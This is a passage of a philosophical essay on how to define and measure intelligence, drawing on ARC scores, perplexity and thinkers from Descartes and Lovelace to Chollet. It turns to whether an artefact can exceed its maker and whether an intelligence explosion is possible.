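Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the new games, while the leading models scored under 1%. The November figures below come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (which quotes ARC Prize's results) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

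| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | no comparable score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The models can now work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, or an unfamiliar game from a limited number of moves, which they mostly could not do in 2025. This is a real gain in learning within the test. But Chollet's denominator also includes everything relevant that a model was exposed to before the test, and the ARC scores leave that out. If a developer trained a model on millions of similar puzzles, its score could go up while its efficiency went down. Keeping the test puzzles hidden makes it harder to memorize answers, but does not prevent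 this kind of practice. We therefore can't infer from the higher scores how much intelligence in Chollet's sense has risen.

Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 are a further complication. The model scored about 30 points higher with the adapted set-up than with the standard one, a difference more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. The adapted set-up therefore presumably deserves some of the credit for the 100%. Anyone who reports such a score has to specify how much outside help the system had, as the range view also requires.

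In practice the ARC tests measure range, with a tight limit on examples and moves. This suggests that the range view could accommodate Chollet's objection by limiting experience as well as time, memory and outside help. "Learn to win this game within 200 moves" is a problem with a clear standard, and a fast learner solves more such problems than a slow one.

The two views still differ on whether past training counts. Imagine two systems that can now do exactly the same things and would learn any new thing equally fast, though one needed far more training to get there. Chollet's formula gives them different scores, and the range view doesn't. We think a student who masters calculus in a week is brighter than one who takes a year, largely because we expect the first student to master the next subject quickly too. Without that expectation, it is hard to see what the difference in intelligence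 would be.

Chen also objects that many studies show children learn better than adults, so if intelligence were efficiency in learning, people would become less intelligent as they grew up. Which of two students learns faster can also change, since one may be faster for the first 90% of a subject and the other for the rest. The range view has the same difficulty, because which student solves more problems depends on when they are tested. Chen also takes Chollet to assume unlimited data and computing power. This seems to be a misreading, as Chollet divides by experience precisely because developers can use so much data.

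### Adaptation when knowledge and resources run short

Pei Wang has a similar motive for defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in this position lacks the information, time or memory to be sure of the best answer, so it has to make do with what it has and change as it gains experience. A calculator is never in this position when it multiplies, because its method guarantees the correct product. This would explain why people feel that something is missing from a machine that only does arithmetic correctly.

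According to Chen, what Wang calls adaptation includes changing the environment as well as oneself, and refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system can be intelligent and still fail. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56% of respondents, who included researchers and AI engineers, agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition. None of the other eight definitions in the survey received as much agreement.

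However, a tester who ignores results cannot easily tell whether a system is making the best use of what it knows. To judge a system that fails at everything, the tester would need some idea of what a better system could have achieved with the same knowledge and resources, and this is again a standard of success under limits. Wang is right that the limits matter, and a test of problems that nobody prepared the system for would reveal more than a test of sums. But someone who measures intelligence by range could use such a test too.

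Chen thinks definitions of intelligence based on adaptation also admit too much. Some viruses can infect several species, and microscopic animals called tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure. Wang can reply that the definition covers only information-processing systems. That excludes a tardigrade's resistance to cold, though perhaps not a bacterium's response to nearby chemicals.

### Prediction as the common element

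Chen's own proposal comes out of a comparison of six definitions. The four criteria are those that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one:

- *Similarity.* The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one.
- *Exactness.* Its wording should be unambiguous.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should help scientists to state general laws. Chen also asks whether researchers can test for it, and whether subjects who do well in the test do well outside it.
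- *Simplicity.* It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

These can conflict. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they moved the word "fish" away from its everyday use but gained a more useful concept. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, however, would give an exact and simple concept of something other than intelligence.

Chen gives the six definitions no numerical scores. The table has the main merit and the main fault that Chen finds in each.

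| Intelligence is ... | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| what IQ tests measure | very useful in research on people | leaves out infants and animals, and developers can build a machine just for the test |
| solving complex problems | simple, and close to how researchers test AI | "complex" has no exact meaning |
| maximizing reward | simple, and useful in AI research | nobody can compare a person's rewards with a machine's |
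| adapting to the environment | widely accepted among experts | too broad |
| learning efficiently | encourages better designs | implies that children are more intelligent than adults |
| predicting | easy to test | leaves out what a system does with its predictions |

The second row is closest to the range view. Chen points out that easy problems are poor tests, since a slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze. Chen also points out that nobody has defined complexity in a way that suits both people and machines. The range view doesn't need the word "complex" because it counts easy problems too, but anyone using it has to decide how much each problem matters.

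Chen also worries that testers will run out of hard problems to which they know the answers. This worry is serious for questions of ethics or policy, but less so where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no tester knew in advance.

Another of Chen's objections involves a person controlling a very strong, fast and precise robot. The person can now solve many more problems, but is surely no more intelligent than before. A defender of the range view can reply that the robot is a tool and that only the person's unaided range counts. But someone who accepts tool credit and measures intelligence by the total can't give this reply. They must either say that climbing into the robot makes the person more intelligent or drop one of those two premises.

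Chen defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The definition includes benefit because two people can both foresee rain and only one take an umbrella. Prediction can be *spontaneous*, needing no outside trigger, as when someone plans a route across a city, or *reactive*, as when someone gets out of the way of a truck. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls *gainability*, is the ability to think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be.

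The prediction view may not be a rival to the range view. Benefiting from a prediction means reaching some goal, and a goal supplies a standard of success. Chen says that prediction explains how a system solves problems, gains rewards and adapts. If so, prediction is a cause of wide range, much as Legg and Hutter treat reasoning and planning as causes of success. The two views differ over systems that solve problems without predicting anything, such as calculators, and many people will share Chen's reluctance to call those intelligent.

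Chen's verdict on existing AI is less persuasive. In January 2026 Chen judged that the AI agents widely used in business lacked spontaneous prediction or gainability, and so could not count as intelligent. Nine months later a Claude model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, which seems very different from dodging a truck. Chen could still object that the model gained nothing by it, but the dispute would then be about whether the model has interests, and no longer about whether it can predict.

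### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), puts forward a purer form of the prediction view. He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. On this view, progress in AI is largely progress in prediction, which *perplexity* measures.

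A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *N* tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is *e* raised to this power. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the model's *loss*. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can give short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes about 2 bits to store, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10.

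OpenAI measured 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over sets of problems, which is that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes. A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot improve on that score, but it can keep getting better at predicting text. Perplexity must have a floor, because text is not fully predictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions Pachocki's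 admission that nobody knows where that floor is.

Pachocki also suggested that AI companies could use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But developers then train the model further by *reinforcement learning*, rewarding it for tasks such as solving science problems and writing working code, and the loss figures don't cover this second stage.

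Comparing models by loss rather than capability can make a large difference. Lorica repeats Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored only 137.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as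 they did among the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues say a company could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains "Z", so it would look less intelligent than it was.

Both sides of this dispute judge perplexity by the problems that models can solve. Its defenders point out that falls in loss have accompanied advances in mathematics, reasoning and computer security, while its critics point out that models with equal losses have different abilities. Their shared standard is a reason to treat perplexity as a way of forecasting a system's range, though a rough one because it gives only a single number. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying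 that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

### Whether all minds fit on one line

Kaplan's argument relies on capability scores, so it also rests on the assumption that one number can rank every model. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments, which is close to the range view. But there are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. To get a single score, someone has to sort the tasks into kinds and weight each kind, and an equally plausible sorting and weighting would give a very different score.

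They also object to using "human level" as a mark on the scale. They think judging a chess program by its performance in traffic is a little like a dolphin judging us by our echolocation. People once considered chess a pinnacle of intellect, but stopped when machines mastered it. The standard also favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

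Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no change, yet a program that had labelled it correctly gets it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. This counts against critics who took the errors as proof that the programs never grasped what they were labelling. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't take that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

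The range view is compatible with nearly all of this, because a range is a set of problems and need not be reduced to a number. The ceiling claim is about whether one range contains another, so the argument against a single scale does not affect it. The argument does count against universal intelligence, and against the claim that a calculator is simply more, or simply less, intelligent than its builder.

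We can still compare some systems when neither one's range contains the other's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, although the programs play better chess. When nearly all reasonable ways of weighting problems agree, it matters little that the choice among them is arbitrary. And an employer who needs a translator has a good reason to weight translation heavily, even if others don't share that reason.

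### Whether language models have reached human level

These views lead to different answers on whether language models already have human-level intelligence, which people have argued over throughout 2026. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a typical standard from Google DeepMind, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". On the range view, the answer depends on which tasks are on the list. The case for "yes" is strong if the list consists of typed problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and the ARC puzzles. It is weaker if the list includes judging philosophical arguments, at which METR found the models worse than people, and weaker still if it includes manual dexterity.

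Someone who agrees with Block could accept all the test results and still ask how the models produce their answers. The argument from size at least shows that the models cannot be looking up answers in a complete table of conversations. A follower of Chollet could object for longer, because even a perfect score on every test would not show how much training the model had needed, and language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chen answered no in January, saying the models lacked spontaneous prediction and gainability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject the question because they think there is no well-defined level for a model to reach.

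The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, takes a position in between. Schneider reserves "strict" general intelligence for systems that nobody could tell apart from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots don't meet this standard, but they have some general intelligence and already surpass people in several ways. To meet it, they would have to get worse at some things and better at others. Schneider therefore warns that superintelligence may surprise anyone who expects AI to behave just like a person first, because a machine could overtake us without ever resembling us.

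## The case that no artefact can exceed its maker

Schneider's warning assumes that people can build a machine that overtakes them. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt this because they question where a device's extra abilities could come from, or what kind of maker could supply them. Their doubts do not depend on who gets the credit for a calculator's sums, so rejecting maker's credit does not answer them.

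### Descartes's causal principle

René Descartes says in the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. If the effect had more, the surplus would have come from nothing, which he thought impossible. His example is that only something at least as perfect as heat can heat a cold object.

Descartes used the principle to prove that God exists, since he thought only an infinite being could have caused his idea of one. He also applied it to machines. He told a critic that if someone has an idea of a very intricate machine, the intricacy must come from somewhere. The person may have seen such a machine, know a great deal of mechanics, or be clever enough to have invented it.

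Replacing "reality" with "ability" turns the principle into an argument for the ceiling claim. The argument implies that programmers who play mediocre chess cannot write a program that plays brilliantly, because they lack the ability they would have to give it.

But Descartes's scale of reality doesn't support this substitution. He ranked things by what they depend on for their existence. The shape of a stone has less reality than the stone, because a shape can't exist without something that has it, and the stone has less reality than God. A good chess player has no more reality than a bad one on this scale.

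The principle that a cause must contain whatever it produces is false as a claim about abilities. A whetstone can't slice bread, but it can sharpen a blunt knife until the knife can. Descartes allowed that a cause may contain its effect in a higher form, so a defender could say that the whetstone contains sharpness in that way. But the only evidence for this is that whetstones sharpen knives. If "contains" means "can produce", then every cause contains its effects, and mediocre players who write a brilliant chess program contain its brilliance.

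Descartes's principle applies only to a thing's total cause. The friar Marin Mersenne relayed an objection to the *Meditations* that lifeless sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants. Descartes replied that either animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. Similarly, the total cause of a chess program's ability includes the computer, the electricity and any games it learned from, as well as the programmers. Even if the total cause limits that ability, the limit does not depend on the programmers alone.

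### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answers

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace raised a more specific doubt in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If programmers have to specify every step, they seem to already know how to do anything the machine does. Ashby's critic had much the same worry.

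However, a programmer can order a machine to find an answer without knowing it. Turing mentions the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The programmer can order the machine to try 51, 52, 53 and so on until a number works, which happens at 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). The programmer could do this search on paper, but an equally short order can start a search that would take a person thousands of years and that the machine may finish within an hour.

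Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so if a machine that originates things is possible, the engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed.

Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines surprised him very often, mainly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought people who deny this assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is false, since the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a beginner who has just learned them can't find it.

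Surprise is weak evidence of originality, because dice surprise people too. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. His argument from surprise shows that a programmer need not have worked out a machine's answers beforehand, but it doesn't show whether a more careful programmer could have done so.

Turing's better answer is the *child machine*. He guessed that a program good enough for the imitation game might need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so sixty programmers would need some fifty years, even if they never threw anything away. So he suggested writing a much simpler program, similar to a child's mind, and teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's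 judgment in place of natural selection. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but a pupil learns very little from each one, so the teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" then no longer fits, because the teacher knows how to order the machine to learn but may not know how to order it to do what it has learned.

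A follower of Lovelace can still object that the programmer wrote the rules by which the machine learns, and that these never change. Turing accepted this, but said that the rules that do change are of a more modest kind, and he referred readers to the Constitution of the United States. He presumably meant that a constitution can stay the same while the laws passed under it change. The people who write a constitution do not write, or even foresee, every later law. Similarly, what a learning machine can eventually do depends on its lessons as well as its programmer.

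For a long time, experience seemed to support Lovelace's view. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes half a century of attempts to build a program that could keep improving itself. The programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside the area their programmers had marked out, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Some researchers concluded that the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit was a mistake, which they called the *bootstrap fallacy*. Hall thought they were right about many particular programs, but that nobody had shown they were right about all possible ones.

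### Where the extra ability would come from

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly finds only two possible sources for the extra ability of a creation that surpasses its creator, and neither satisfies him. The ability may come from nothing. Evolution is a very dumb process that works by what Kelly calls the single yes or no of death, yet it produced human minds. Or the ability may come from a greater intelligence behind the universe, and ours is a small part that has leaked out of it. In that case the lesser never creates the greater, but Kelly says this doesn't help anyone who wants to program a computer.

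Kelly's more serious doubt is whether people in particular can build a mind better than their own. A frog cannot write software that catches flies better than a frog does, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't build a better mind. So a maker presumably needs some minimum intelligence to build its superior, and nobody has proved that people have it. We can imagine a mind greater than ours, but only vaguely, and imagining something is much easier than building it. Evolution doesn't remove this doubt, because it shows that a lesser thing can produce a greater one over billions of years, but not that human engineers can.

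An engineer can, however, explain where extra ability comes from. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any data from human games. According to Scientific American, it played itself millions of times and improved within days by as much as a person might in a lifetime. It then defeated the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. Its extra ability came from playing itself. Each game was an experiment whose result the designers didn't know in advance, and the program kept whatever tended to win. Evolution can gain ability in a similar way, because survival depends on how well a body works in its surroundings. In both cases the new ability has a source, but the maker doesn't need to have that ability beforehand.

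Kelly calls the evidence that people can build something better than themselves "negative and bleak", and sees promise only in Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. This view is out of date. AlphaGo Zero alone would make it doubtful, and the new 3-SAT algorithm was a much greater achievement than winning a board game.

Kelly also underrated Deep Blue. Kasparov had lost his composure because he was certain that a human player was behind one of its moves, and Kelly infers that an intelligence very much like a human's had beaten Kasparov. But Deep Blue's strength should be judged by the result of the match, since Kasparov's mistake is evidence only about the style of one move. The part of Kelly's doubt that still holds is that a machine can surpass us at chess, Go or even mathematics without surpassing us at everything.

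### Bringsjord and the levels of computing power

In 2012 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord gave a mathematical argument for a ceiling on what a maker can build. Computer scientists rank types of machine by the problems they could solve given unlimited time. A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because with enough open brackets it runs out of states to count them. A universal machine has unlimited memory, so it can write the number down, but it cannot solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that could, for instance by completing infinitely many steps.

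Bringsjord argued that a machine on the universal level can never create one on a higher level. Suppose an ordinary program wrote the complete design of a device that solved the halting problem, and an ordinary computer could calculate the device's answers from that design. The computer could then solve the halting problem itself, which is impossible. The limit therefore holds for any device whose answers can be calculated from its design, however much time or memory is available.

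Bringsjord was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. Bringsjord concluded that this could not happen, because ordinary AI could not rise above its own level. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity*, answers that intelligence in the usual sense varies enormously within a single level. If people compute nothing that a universal machine cannot, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all on the same level. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that anyone is near the top of that level, so an artefact could be far more intelligent than its maker and still be on the same level.

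This reply seems decisive. The levels are even coarser than Chalmers says. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking a supercomputer is a finite-state machine, like a traffic-light controller. A ranking that puts the two at the same level is of little use for comparing what they can do in an hour.

Chalmers also points out that the mathematics applies only to a machine that uses its own resources and has digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, an ordinary computer with robot arms might collect the right materials and build a device that uses those processes. The argument about the design would then fail, because nobody could calculate the device's answers. Nobody knows whether nature contains such processes, but if it doesn't, people cannot be above the universal level either.

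Bringsjord also argues that people are on a higher level than AI, so AI can never reach that level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are on a higher level. Even if they are, something in the brain must put them there, and engineers might learn to use it. Bringsjord's definition of AI does allow for superhuman machines. In a 2022 interview with Mind Matters, he described "real AI" as the attempt to build an artefact that can match, "maybe even exceed", what people do when they use their intellectual skills. An artefact could presumably surpass people at many of those skills without solving the halting problem.

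### Deutsch and the reach of explanation

The physicist David Deutsch is confident that people can build thinking machines, but denies that they could understand anything people can't. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he bases the first claim on the universality of computation. A program could in principle emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like. The brain is a physical object, so a computer could do whatever a brain does, although Deutsch thought nobody was close to knowing how.

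The second claim depends on what thinking is. Deutsch (2019) reserves the word for processes that can create explanations, and follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people do this by making conjectures and criticizing them. He concludes that every thinking thing, biological or artificial, has to create explanations "in fundamentally the same way". Hardware makes no permanent difference, because people can add to it. For example, a device could compute the signals and chemical changes that a missing part of somebody's brain would have produced. In a 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that people and artificial general intelligence "have the same range". If so, an artefact can at most match its makers.

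In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a more advanced mind may solve problems by methods we wouldn't recognize as solutions. The example also fits Deutsch's view, because a patient teacher could have explained the gas laws to that person. Deutsch can say that any superhuman machine would be like the teacher, with more knowledge but no ability to understand things that its pupils could never learn.

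Some critics deny that people are so general. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) compares testers of intelligence to a drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. We test for intelligence in areas we find easy to understand, and then conclude that ours is general. This is a fair warning about tests, but it does not refute Deutsch, because people keep learning to think about things that don't come naturally. Hall notes that nobody can visualize a four-dimensional object, but people can learn to predict its properties, and this gets easier with practice.

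A better reply is that Deutsch's "range" has no time limit. A doctor who would need 200 years to find the right treatment cannot help today's patient. If range means what a system can do under stated limits, speed and memory determine much of it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that holds a trillion. The two might be able to understand the same things given infinite time, but in practice some of the machine's explanations would be beyond us.

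Hall calculates that, at the rate computers were improving in 2007, a program that could do everything a person can would run a thousand times faster ten years later on hardware of the same cost. With that speed alone, it could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would be at least 158 million times as fast as the whole project. Deutsch could maintain that it has the same range as its makers, but only by ignoring its speed, which is almost everything interesting about it.

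Deutsch might reply that the makers could use fast hardware too. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, questioned whether people can extend the speed and memory of their brains as far as they like. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. People can have a computer check the proof, but that extends their aided range, and it is doubtful whether they have understood more. Deutsch's argument is therefore best read as a claim about what people could understand eventually. That claim may well be true, and it is compatible with artefacts that solve far more than their makers within any time that matters to them.

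### Civilizations as the real makers

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who later devised the ARC tests, argued that no individual can design an intelligence in a lifetime. Otherwise, he reasoned, one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it. He thinks the real builder is civilization, meaning billions of brains together with their books, computers, mathematics and science. In his view, civilization may eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any one person, but these brains will not be able to build anything more intelligent than themselves, "no more than any of us can".

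Chollet supported this by arguing that intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings. A talented person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. He therefore thought a superhuman brain in an ordinary situation would achieve about as much as a clever person. Most people with very high IQs do not solve great scientific problems or take over the world.

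The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, quotes Chiang's view that repeated self-improvement happens at the level of "human civilization as a whole", and mostly agrees with it. Chiang added that being intelligent does not enable anyone to make something else more intelligent. Many people have very high IQs, yet none of them knows how to raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100 or make an animal as clever as a person.

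Chollet's argument from the billions of people who have failed is the weakest part of this case. A commenter in a forum discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the same reasoning would show that nobody can ever solve an unsolved problem. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and then one of them proved it with Claude's help. Nearly all of the billions also lived before computers, so most of the failures Chollet counts were not real attempts.

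Chiang's examples are better, but they concern improving existing brains. Programmers can change a few million connections in software, test whether it reasons better and undo the change if not, on as many copies as they can run, which nobody can do with a living brain. The ignorance that prevents us from making a dog cleverer may therefore be less of an obstacle to building a clever machine.

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that even if it takes a whole civilization of human brains to build an intelligent machine, it does not follow that it takes a whole civilization of machines to build a better one. That would follow if no single agent could get much further on a problem than a civilization that had worked hard on it. Go is a counterexample, because AlphaGo Zero took only three days to surpass everything that generations of players had learned. People also don't combine their abilities very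 efficiently. Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The rules never change, a program can play millions of games quickly, and the winner is never in doubt. Someone building a more intelligent machine may have to wait months for an experiment's result and then argue about how to measure it. Yudkowsky is right that Chollet needs to explain why building AI should be so different from playing Go, but these differences are a plausible start to an explanation.

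Hall suggests a more direct way around the problem. A single scientist has limited memory and dies after a few decades, while the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Someone who could build one machine as intelligent as a scientist could build many and have them work together as scientists do. If civilization is the real maker, people may be able to build a civilization of machines.

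The ceiling claim also depends on who counts as the maker. A system more intelligent than any person exceeds its maker if the maker is one engineer, but if the maker is civilization, the system has to solve more than everyone together. Chollet can therefore accept machines far more intelligent than any of us and still believe that nothing has exceeded its maker. He also thinks that new AI systems will become part of the civilization that builds them. If we always count an artefact as part of its maker, it can never solve more than its maker does. But this follows from how we define the maker, and it leaves open whether the system can solve more than civilization could before building it.

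### One step up and many steps up

Chollet and Chiang were mainly arguing against an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, these design better ones still, and machines soon become much more intelligent than people. The claim that no maker can build anything more intelligent than itself rules out even the first step of this process. It is easily confused with the claim that repeated steps would not speed up, which someone can accept while believing that every machine will build a slightly better one.

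The table shows four ways intelligence scores might develop if the original maker scores 100 and each machine builds the next.

| Gain from each maker to its machine | 1st machine | 2nd machine | 10th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the most the ceiling claim allows) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10, then half the previous gain each time | 110 | 115 | just under 120 |
| 10 each time | 110 | 120 | 200 |
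| 10% each time | 110 | 121 | 259 |

Every machine in the last three rows is more intelligent than its maker, but only in the last row do the gains grow. In the second row the scores never reach 120, however many machines there are. (Progress could also speed up if each machine took less time to build than the one before.)

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the point about shrinking gains in reply to Chalmers. Chalmers answers that his argument assumed each step would bring at least some fixed gain. He bases this assumption on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in designers' intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of what they can design. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that machines could become far more intelligent than us, but he would be surprised if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence.

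Chalmers also relays a parody that suggests the thesis is not obvious. Suppose we taught someone to be better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, including teaching people to teach. This superteacher could produce an even better teacher, who could produce a better one still, and so on in a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Machines may be different, since a designer can give a new machine more memory or a faster processor, but that needs an argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concludes that the leading arguments for rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported.

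Chollet's best evidence is about growth too. He claims that science has made linear progress even though the number of researchers and the power of their tools have grown enormously. Physics, for example, advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. In a later conversation, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls repeated self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck. Chiang also seems to allow for some improvement. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes him presuming that "some improvement is possible" in how general a system is, and objecting only to the idea that there is almost no limit to it.

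The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with more of Chollet's essay than he expected to. He accepts that intelligence alone does not explain why some people have had great influence, and mentions the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build new computers. Barak expects this to continue, mainly because people will keep using their tools to build better ones, rather than because anyone will simulate a population of geniuses.

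Barak and Chollet disagree about the pace of progress, and which of them is right depends on how one measures it. Neither has a measure that the other would have to accept. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, but he blames human bureaucracies, which a single machine would not have. He also points out that the world economy has long grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks.

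The ceiling claim does not depend on the outcome. If people use their tools to build better tools, at whatever pace, the new tools can do things that the old ones couldn't. Chollet even gives an example of a machine that exceeds its maker. He lists robotics, in which better manufacturing robots can manufacture better manufacturing robots, among the many self-improving systems that he says have never exploded. The process may be slow and have plenty of bottlenecks, but at each step a machine helps to make one that is better at manufacturing than it is.

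## The case that an artefact can exceed its maker

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby tried to answer people who doubt that a maker can build its superior and ask where the extra ability would come from. His critic thinks that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers, cogs and pulleys, has noticed that nobody gets more work out of a machine than they put in, and concludes that no machine could ever amplify a man's power.

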